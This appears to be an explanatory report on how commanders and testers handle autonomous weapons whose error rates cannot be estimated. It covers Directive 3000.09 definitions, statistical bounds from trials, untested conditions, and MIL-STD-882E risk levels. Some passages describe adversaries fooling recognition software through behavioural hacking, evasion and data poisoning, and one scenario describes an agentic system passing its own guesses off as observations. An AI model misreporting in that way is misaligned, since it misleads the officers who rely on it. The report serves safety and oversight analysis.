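# Rules of Engagement and Doctrine for Autonomous Weapons Whose Risks Cannot Be Estimated

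## Autonomous weapons, rules of engagement and residual risk

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces control such weapons much as they control others, through testing, legal review, doctrine, training and orders about when troops may fire. Most of these controls rely on an estimate of how well the weapon works, and sometimes nobody can give one. For example, a commander's staff may propose using a loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack) against mobile missile launchers, even though its makers cannot say how often it will attack a civilian truck instead. The commander still has to decide whether to launch it, where, and within what limits.

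The most detailed public rules for that decision are American. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, covers the design, testing, fielding and use of weapons with autonomous functions, but not mines, cyber tools or unarmed drones. It does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The published debate uses the January 2023 definitions, so anyone relying on them for a live decision should check whether an update has replaced them.

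### Who selects the target

The Pentagon classifies a weapon by the part a human plays in choosing its targets, not by its technical sophistication. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis, the Israeli Harpy arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. It has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s, without image recognition.

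An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", in the words of the Department of Defense. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive's first version in 2012, gives the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships as an example in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). Such supervision helps only if the operator has enough time to intervene. An operator with four seconds to judge an incoming track may not manage to override the weapon, even though the design allows it.

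A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track them, rank them and time the shot. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, were semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, a human picked the target, and the munition could pursue it even after losing its data link. Other writers call the three arrangements human out of the loop, on the loop and in the loop.

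Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An analysis in Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier and that has since scattered. If the swarm now searches the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers them. The same analysis describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly run a whole mission alone but which users have operated with a human approving each attack. A test in which an operator approves every shot measures the risk of the weapon and operator together, so the result does not carry over to use without the approval step.

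Analysts also disagree about what has already been fielded. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and Just Security treats it as a working example. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest. Much of the disagreement comes from different standards. The paper's standard is a machine that plans its own route, navigates without GPS and chooses how to strike, which is far more than the directive's definition requires. Its main proposal is to count targeting software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. There is a practical reason to take this seriously, because if the software nominates the wrong truck, a missile that flies perfectly will destroy that truck, and no test of the missile would have revealed the problem.

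### Four kinds of instruction

Several kinds of instruction govern the use of a fielded weapon, and different offices issue them. The allocation below follows the directive and US military usage.

| Instruction | Who issues it | What it can forbid (illustrations) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine: approved guidance on how forces and weapons are to be employed | The military departments and Special Operations Command; the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for joint forces | Whole ways of employing the weapon, such as sending it over towns |
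| Rules of engagement: orders on when, where, against whom and how to use force | Competent military authority | Particular engagements, such as any attack on vehicles near a named road |
| Weapon system safety rules: guidance on serious accident hazards | Competent authority | Dangerous handling or firing, such as arming the munition above friendly troops |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures: the drills a unit follows | The same bodies that issue doctrine | Steps in the wrong order, such as switching on the seeker before the munition reaches its search area |

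Rules of engagement are the hardest of these to study from outside. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference for US military lawyers, reproduces the official definition, under which the rules set the "circumstances and limitations" for starting or continuing combat. It cannot reproduce important parts of the standing US rules because they are classified Secret. Public guides partly fill the gap. One is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which British, Canadian, Australian and American drafters wrote without committing their governments to its views.

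Doctrine and tactics carry more weight for autonomous weapons than for most others, because the Department of Defense tells combatant commanders to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing, training, doctrine, tactics and approval. Doctrine that confines a munition to the open sea therefore limits the commander. Tactics can also determine how a weapon is classified. Some homing missiles that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target is in view when the seeker activates. If a crew skips the procedure, the missile may select a target the crew did not choose. Rules of engagement can restrict use further for a given operation, but permission to fire does not extend the uses that officials approved.

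### Risk, and how much of it is acceptable

Safety engineers define risk as the severity of a harm combined with its probability. Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, uses this definition, and the directive requires developers to apply the standard. Severity is often easier to estimate, because anyone who knows the warhead and the search area can describe the worst plausible strike. The commander with the loitering munition does not know the probability and so has no risk estimate, meaning a supported statement of how likely and how severe a given harm is under stated conditions of use.

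Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, such as a self-destruct timer, a boundary on the search area or a ban on night flights. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed despite that risk. If nobody could estimate the initial risk, nobody can quantify the residual risk, though a safeguard may still clearly help. For example, a munition confined to one side of a river will not hit trucks on the other side, whatever its error rate, unless its navigation fails.

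The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, but not civilian deaths within those limits. Testers cannot count errors under this definition until someone has written down what was intended. For example, a strike on an enemy fuel truck is an error if the order was to attack launchers, but a success if the order was to attack military vehicles. Human Rights Watch (2023) listed the rewording of this definition among the problematic changes in the 2023 directive.

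The Pentagon defines minimising failures as making unintended engagements less likely and less harmful, down to "acceptable levels", while keeping the weapon able to do its job. It expressly does not mean the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable up to a point, since a weapon could reach the lowest risk by never engaging anything, and it would then protect nobody on its own side. But the Pentagon attaches no number to "acceptable". It leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, a task that Scharre expected would help settle how safe a weapon must be. He also noticed softer wording in the 2023 text, which has testing and training "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as anticipated, where the 2012 text had them "ensure" it.

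The directive's best-known requirement, that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is similarly open. Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The US government's position, in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is that no single level suits every weapon and setting. That is defensible as general policy, but it leaves the commander without a figure for either the risk or the threshold.

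### Why the estimate is missing

On the commander's desk every missing estimate looks the same. The causes differ, and so do the remedies.

The simplest reason a weapon's risk is unknown is that **nobody measured it**, because no one had the time, money or staff to run a test that was possible. Testing and oversight show some signs of strain in the United States. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors found the office overseeing responsible military AI had filled three of ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. These findings don't show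 that any particular weapon went untested. When a risk is unknown because a possible test wasn't run, the remedy is to run the test and accept the delay.

Sometimes **the error rate cannot be measured in advance**, because it depends partly on tactics the enemy has not yet invented. The Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, and it wants weapons to work against enemies who adapt. Testers playing the enemy can try only the tricks they think of, and a real opponent may invent others during the fighting. For example, an opponent might notice in the third week that the munition looks for a long vehicle with a raised tube, and park its launchers among cement trucks. More trials will reduce the uncertainty about known conditions but not about such adaptations. The remaining option is to limit the damage a wrong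 choice could do.

An estimate may also have been **measured in other conditions**. Suppose, with invented figures, that the munition mistakes one civilian truck in 500 for a launcher, that each mistake is independent of the others, and that no real launcher appears first. On a desert range where it passes 5 trucks per flight, the chance that it attacks one is 1 − (499/500)⁵, or about 1%. Above a highway with 500 trucks, the same software has a 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰ chance of attacking one, or about 63%. In reality the one-in-500 figure would probably change too, with dust, light and local truck designs. Scharre connects the directive's requirement for monitoring after fielding to this brittleness, because a change of surroundings can call for new tests even when the weapon hasn't changed. A commander with such an estimate needs either trials in conditions like those of the planned mission or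 a mission limited to the conditions already tested.

The last cause, and the most avoidable, is that **the estimate exists but did not reach the user**. The commander then needs the report and someone who can explain it, rather than a new test. A classification marking, a contractor's claim to trade secrets or inadequate training can each keep the estimate from the user. Just Security also warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, at the expense of clarity for the troops. The Senate committee bill that Liang describes would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help if units in the field can read it.

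A single weapon can suffer from several of these at once.

### Who knows what

Knowledge about the weapon is spread along a chain of people, and no one in it sees the whole.

The developer, meaning the military programme office and its contractor, knows the weapon's design, the data used to develop its recognition software and which objects the software confuses in the laboratory. Scharre notes that the behaviour of deep neural networks is often hard to explain, so the engineers may know that the software mistakes a certain truck for a launcher without knowing why. They also do not know where a unit will use the weapon.

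Testers know how the weapon behaved, how many times and under what conditions. Developmental testers check it during design, and operational testers try it in conditions similar to combat. Often the most useful thing they know is what they did not test, such as weather that didn't occur during the trials or a decoy nobody had time to build.

The official who approves a weapon compares that evidence with an intended use. Top Pentagon officials approve some autonomous weapons, and the ordinary acquisition authorities approve others. In either case, the official can know which uses the evidence supports but decides too early to know the mission.

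The commander knows the mission's terrain, the enemy's recent habits, how urgent the target is, what other weapons are available, and what the law of war requires in the circumstances. In the invented example, the tester knows the one-in-500 figure and the commander knows about the 500 trucks. Calculating the 63% requires both figures.

The operator knows what the weapon is currently doing only as far as the screen shows it. The Department of Defense requires interfaces to give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An Aegis crew can use both during an engagement, but the operator of a munition that has flown out of radio range cannot, and may learn what it hit only from news reports.

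## Finding out what test results can and cannot show

Suppose testers fly the loitering munition past 300 civilian trucks and it attacks none of them. That doesn't prove it never will. A munition that mistakes one truck in 500 for a launcher would pass this test without an error about 55% of the time. The testers can, however, calculate an upper bound, which is the highest error rate compatible with their results at a stated level of confidence.

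### From clean trials to an upper bound

The calculation treats each pass over a truck as an independent trial with the same unknown chance p of a wrong attack. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time. They set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

upper bound at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

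With 300 clean trials, the bound is 0.99%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean trials. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bounds.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true error rate were above the bound, a test series with no errors would happen less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what people believed about the weapon before the test.

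One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate p to about 1.6%. This is the value at which one failure or none would occur 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05. Someone preparing a hurried briefing would probably quote the observed rate of one in 300, or 0.33%, which is just over a fifth of the bound. Testers who expect an occasional failure can fix the series in advance at 473 trials, which allows one failure and still bounds the rate at 1%. If they instead keep flying after a failure until the bound looks good, the weapon gets repeated chances to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

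The commander needs a figure for the whole mission. Under the same assumptions, if a flight will pass k trucks and no launcher appears first, the chance of a wrong attack is at most 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Clean trials | Bound for one truck | Bound for a flight past 5 trucks | Bound for a flight past 500 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 4.9% | 99% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 39% |
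| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 4.9% |

To keep the mission bound at 5%, testers need about 58 clean trials for every truck the flight will pass. So 300 trials are informative about a flight over empty desert but almost useless for one over a highway. The 99% figure for the highway flight means that the tests have ruled out very little, not that the flight is forecast to go wrong.

### How low a rate testing can reach

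In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used the same kind of model to examine whether testing could demonstrate the failure probabilities expected of flight-control computers, which ran from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

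They also examined a popular shortcut, in which programmers repair the software after each failure, plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted curve implied that the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

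This result applies to failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing a munition against a limit of 1% or 0.1% is still possible and takes hundreds or thousands of trials. But a supplier who quotes a one-in-a-billion error rate for complex software did not get that number from testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood called the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability that way.

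For a weapon, money and range time run out much sooner. At five trucks per flight, 29,956 passes take nearly 6,000 flights.

### Trials unlike the battlefield

A bound calculated from trials applies to the mix of conditions in those trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the mix matters, using software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while one who reverses the proportions measures 86%. Both measurements are correct, but neither predicts the software's accuracy in Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats and it would get 90.7% right.

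The munition poses the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that it mistakes one flatbed truck in 1,000 for a launcher but one cement truck in 25. Its overall error rate then depends on the share of cement trucks in the test. Wiesbrock, who works on obstacle detection for trains, proposes modelling how often each condition occurs where the system will operate, then drawing test cases in those proportions or reweighting old results to match. A railway can count its level crossings, but a commander can seldom say what traffic will use a road in enemy territory next week, so separate results for each type of truck are more useful than an average. They also require more trials. If testers divide 300 error-free trials evenly among ten types of truck, each type gets 30 trials and an upper bound of 9.5% on its error rate.

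Many things vary besides trucks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Repeating a test under identical conditions reveals some of the weapon's variability but little about how it behaves in other conditions, and testing only in ideal conditions leads people to overestimate what it can do. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and its research partners, acknowledges that testers may be unable to complete a sufficient evaluation because they may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

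Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, judged that testing every case in software takes so much computing time that it is almost impossible even for small machine-learning systems. Models that do well on a narrow test can also differ greatly under other conditions. Novak (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, describes an experiment in which Google researchers produced fifty versions of one image-recognition model. All fifty did well on the usual test but performed very differently under stress tests. Some that handled pixelated pictures did badly on high-contrast ones. If a munition's trials include no harsh light, the testers cannot know whether their version can cope with it.

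Testing can miss failures caused by even obvious conditions. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) recounts how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Testing had not revealed how crossing the line would affect the software.

Users also change the conditions by finding new uses for a weapon. The Pentagon's testing guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. A human crew can notice when a new use is going badly, but with an autonomous munition, testers have to do much of the work of proving the new use, and trials of the old use may not cover it.

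Test scores can also be inflated if the software was trained on the test material. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' sets, is never shown to the developers, and includes examples unlike the training data. These requirements prevent inflated scores, but they don't make the test resemble any particular battlefield. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

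### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Random trials measure an average error rate, but an enemy has no reason to present average conditions. Suppose the munition wrongly attacks every truck whose tarpaulin is folded a certain way, and that one truck in 200 has this fold. A test of 300 random passes would miss the flaw about 22% of the time. An enemy who found it could fold the tarpaulins that way on every truck along a road, to waste munitions or to cause civilian deaths and film them. The error rate on that road would rise from 0.5% to 100% without any change to the weapon.

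Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, meaning that an opponent exploits predictable behaviour without breaking into the computer. He also cites an experiment in which image classifiers labelled static and wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A rule that the munition may attack only when its software is highly confident would not have prevented such errors.

The Department of Defense requires testers to act as the enemy in live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems, using counter-AI techniques such as evasion (deceiving the system with manipulated inputs) and data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from). These tests mainly show which attacks work. The attacks' success rate is much less informative because it depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

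### Software that changes after the test

The n in the formula counts trials of one particular weapon with one version of its software. When a developer updates the recognition software, n strictly speaking goes back to zero. If 300 clean trials preceded the update and 30 followed it, the bound for the new version is 9.5%, not the 0.9% that 330 trials would give. The count also restarts when engineers fix the cause of a test failure and want to drop that failure from the count, because the repaired weapon, however good the repair, is a different munition that has not yet been tested.

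A developer can argue that the old trials still count because an update changed only the battery gauge. This engineering argument may well be right, but someone other than the developer should check it, ideally by rerunning a sample of the old trials.

Some systems keep learning in service, so they can change without an update. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, a change people might barely notice. Test results describe such a system only as it was when tested, and new learning can eventually overwrite nearly all the original training. The guidebook says these systems are not yet widespread.

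*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. One assumption is that test evidence stays current until somebody declares a change. An agent that keeps a memory can start behaving differently under the same version number, so nothing prompts a new test. In one of the paper's scenarios, a ship-tracking system gives the next watch officer a mix of real observations and its own guesses. The paper covers planning and command software, not weapon seekers. A munition whose software cannot change in flight avoids most of this problem, but if it gets its search area from an agent with memory, changes in the agent's behavior can send the munition to the wrong place.

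Their remedy, which also suits weapons, is to set conditions under which each piece of evidence expires and to make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The Pentagon already has programme managers set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Kapusta and colleagues also want revalidation at intervals or after particular events.

### Copies that fail together

If one munition misjudges a truck, another with the same software and the same view will usually make the same mistake, whereas two gunners may judge the truck differently. Scharre argued that this is a central difference between human and machine error, because a flaw in one weapon probably exists in every other weapon of its type.

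Suppose 20 munitions each have a 1% chance of a wrong attack. If their errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one goes wrong and practically no chance that all of them do. If the errors instead come from a shared flaw, which a certain kind of dust sets off on one day in 100, all 20 munitions attack the wrong thing on that day and none do on the other 99. Both cases average 0.2 wrong attacks per launch of 20. A commander might reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second, but trials of one munition at a time, spread over many days, cannot show which risk the munitions carry.

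Designers sometimes hope to get around the limits of testing by adding a second program to check the first. Butler and Finelli analyzed a system of three separately written programs that vote, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run and one run per second. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², which is a million times higher. They also reported an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two recognition programs trained on the same photographs of launchers would presumably also tend to fail together.

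Dependence between trials also inflates the trial count. Three hundred passes over one parked truck at noon give little more evidence than a single trial. Five trucks on one flight share the same light and dust, so it is better to count flights than trucks. Sixty error-free flights, each past five trucks, give a bound of 4.9% per flight, as in the table, without assuming that trucks on the same flight are independent. Testers still have to vary the days, the places and the individual munitions.

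### Accidents that nobody can forecast

Scharre's 2016 report looked beyond single flaws, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The theory concerns complex systems that are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. According to the theory, accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable over a long enough time, and engineers often cannot predict their rate.

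The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal shut off two cooling pumps. The backup cooling failed because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was simple, but testing each part separately would not have revealed the combination. Scharre saw the same pattern in military systems, including the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

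The theory has a weakness as a guide to decisions, because "inevitable over a long enough time" is compatible with almost any safety record and gives a commander no way to choose between two complex weapons. Scharre also addressed a narrow question, assuming that the weapon worked under most conditions and comparing it only with a semi-autonomous equivalent.

His idea of damage potential is more useful. It means the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it, and it depends on the warhead, the kind of target, the speed of engagement, the ammunition carried, the range and the delay before a human can act. He compared the HARM, an American anti-radar missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, with the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have far more opportunities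 to hit the wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. A commander can work out damage potential from the fuel load, the ammunition and a map, without knowing the weapon's error rate.

### Simulation, expert judgement and ranges

**Simulation** allows many more test runs than live flights can. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties to build statistical confidence. Testers can also simulate conditions too rare or dangerous to stage. But 30,000 error-free simulated passes establish an upper bound on the error rate only in the simulator. If the simulated dust is too thin or the trucks are too tidy, every pass contains the same mistake, and more passes will not expose it. The Department of Defense therefore requires formal checks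 of how faithfully a simulation represents both the weapon and its surroundings.

Live trials can discredit a simulation much more easily than they can confirm it. If a simulation correctly bounds the error rate at 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing any failure in 300 live passes is at most 3%, so a single live failure is a strong reason to distrust the simulator. A live series with no failures is weak support, because a munition with an error rate of 1 in 500, twenty times the bound, would complete 300 passes without a failure more than half the time.

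**Expert judgement** is most valuable for deciding what to test. An engineer who knows that the seeker relies on heat can tell the testers to try trucks with hot engines on cold nights. Judgement becomes risky when someone turns it into a number. Statisticians can combine a prior belief with test data, but the result may depend mostly on the belief. If an engineer's confidence is given the weight of 3,000 clean trials that nobody flew, adding it to the 300 real ones lowers the upper limit from 1% to about 0.09%, and ten-elevenths of the evidence for the new limit is opinion. Such opinions can be wrong. With the voting programs, it seemed sensible that separate teams would make separate mistakes, but the experiment showed otherwise. An expert's figure should therefore appear beside the test result, with the reasons for it, and not be combined with it.

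**Probability ranges** are a more candid way to report ignorance. After 300 clean trials, "between zero and 1%" is a fair summary for the tested conditions. Nothing in the trials favours 0.5%, though people tend to take the middle of a range as the best guess. The range accounts only for chance variation in the trials, so even a narrow one can be badly wrong if the trials were unrepresentative or the software has changed. A sensible way to use a range is to check whether the decision would be the same at both ends. For a flight past five trucks, the range is zero to 4.9%, and a commander with an urgent target may accept either end. For the highway, it is zero to 99%, which is too wide to base any decision on.

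### The evidence statement

Recent work on military AI favours narrow claims over general assurances. Kapusta and colleagues limit their central claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". Richard and colleagues argue that the weak point is usually the reasoning that connects test results to behaviour in the field, so a programme can complete every required test and still have little basis for predicting what its system will do. The Pentagon's test manual calls for model cards and data cards, short documents that record a model's capabilities, its limits and the sources of its data. A commander needs an even shorter document, like the example below, which uses invented figures.

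| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Weapon and software | Loitering munition, recognition software version 4.2, no learning in flight |
| What counted as a failure | Starting an attack on anything other than a missile launcher |
| Conditions tested | Desert range, daylight, dry weather, light dust; flatbed and box trucks, no other traffic |
| Trials | 60 live flights on 20 days, each past 5 trucks |
| Failures | None |
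| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 4.9% per flight; about 1% per truck if passes are independent |
| Simulation, reported separately | 30,000 passes, 2 failures, both with the sun low |
| Conditions never tested | Night, rain, towns, busy roads, cement trucks, jamming, decoys, several munitions at once |
| Expires when | The seeker or its software changes, or the enemy starts using a new decoy |

The tester should give the bound without calling it low or acceptable, since assigning a risk level is a separate step. The tester must also state the definition of failure, because a different order would change the count. The two simulated failures should stay in the report even though the live tests had none, because they give the commander reason to be wary of flights at dawn and dusk.

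A commander considering the highway will find busy roads and cement trucks on the list of untested conditions, and will know that neither the 4.9% nor the 1% applies. The list can never be complete, because it includes only the gaps somebody thought of. If the tester leaves it empty, the commander should send the statement back as unfinished.

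## Assigning a risk level when no probability is known

The tester's evidence statement goes to the programme office, where safety engineers use it to assign a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The level determines, among other things, how senior the official who accepts the risk must be. American programmes follow Military Standard 882E, whose original text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) includes a change dated September 27, 2023. The standard has one method for hazards in general and another for software, which seldom has the failure records that engineers have for a valve or a fuse.

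### Severity, probability and the matrix

The engineers start from a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to an unplanned harmful event. One hazard of the loitering munition is that its recognition software may take a civilian truck for a missile launcher. The engineers put each hazard into one of four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
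- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

The scale's highest category, Catastrophic, begins at one death, so the death of one truck driver gets the same rating as the deaths of forty people on a bus. The scale therefore cannot distinguish a munition with a very small warhead from one that could destroy a market.

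The engineers then choose a probability level. They should prefer representative data, but where they have none, they use word descriptions. An optional appendix gives example figures. The matrix combines probability and severity into a risk level.

| Probability level | Description for a fleet | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Continuously experienced | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
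| Probable | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

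A sixth probability level, Eliminated, is for hazards that can no longer occur. A hazard that could kill rates at least Medium unless it is eliminated, and "no amount of doctrine, training, [or] warning" can eliminate it. An order to stay away from roads may make wrong attacks much rarer, but the hazard would still rate at least Medium.

After 300 clean passes, the upper bound is 0.99% per truck, which is Occasional, so the risk is High. Lowering it to Serious would take about 3,000 clean passes, and to Medium about 3 million. A team that used the observed rate of zero instead could call the hazard Improbable and get Medium from the same 300 passes. The standard's rules for assigning probability don't cover confidence levels, so anyone who receives a risk level should ask which figure it was based on.

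The risk level also depends on what the engineers count. The appendix lets them count mishaps per firing, per flight hour or over the life of one item, among other measures. Suppose the munition wrongly attacks one truck in 5,000. That rate is Remote when counted per truck, and the risk is Serious. The chance of at least one wrongful attack during a flight over a highway with 500 trucks is about 9.5%, which is Probable, and the risk is High. Programmes must at least write down the numerical definitions they use.

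Without figures, the engineers have only the written descriptions of the probability levels. The descriptions for a single item suit equipment that serves for years. A Probable mishap, for example, will happen "several times in the life of an item", but a loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack. The fleet descriptions work better, though they depend on how many munitions the force will launch.

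The bigger problem is that the standard has no probability level for "unknown". An engineer with no idea of the error rate must still pick a level, and choosing Occasional instead of Remote raises the risk from Serious to High. Someone reading the matrix cannot tell whether the level was guessed or measured.

Engineers must also look for ways to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. The standard ranks eliminating the hazard through design first, followed by design changes that reduce it, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Rules of engagement are a kind of procedure. The standard therefore ranks a written order not to let the munition cross a river below a navigation unit that stops it from crossing, which is an engineered feature.

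### The route for software

The Department of Defense says the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers therefore use the software's degree of control over the hardware instead. Smith's (2012) conference briefing, *MIL-STD-882E*, describes four steps. Engineers identify a hazard and its risk, assign a software control category, combine that category with the severity to get a criticality index, and check whether the developer has done the required analysis and testing. The index determines how much analysis and testing the software needs, which is called the level of rigour.

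The table shows the results for a hazard that could kill someone.

| Control category | What the software does | Criticality index | Default risk level if the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | High |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | High |
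| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | Serious |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap | 3 | Medium |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | None |

These names don't match the ones in Directive 3000.09. A weapon that picks its own targets while an operator stands ready to stop it is autonomous under the directive, but its software may be semi-autonomous under the standard. A briefing that describes the weapon only as "semi-autonomous" could therefore mislead a commander about whether the weapon or the operator selects the targets.

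A loitering munition might fly beyond radio range, where software alone decides whether to attack. A wrong attack could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. Nobody can intervene, so the software belongs in category 1, and its criticality index is 1. The developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 the code analysis is no longer required, and at index 3 neither is the design analysis.

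If the code analysis is unfinished on the delivery date, then under the standard "the contributions to system risk will be documented as HIGH". The programme manager must then record whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the High risk. The rule stops the programme from treating unfinished analysis as evidence of low risk, though it doesn't ban the weapon.

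An abort link that gave an operator time to stop the attack could move the software to category 2, but the index and the default would stay the same. If an operator had to complete every attack command and independent backups covered each hazard, the software would move to category 3, with a default of Serious.

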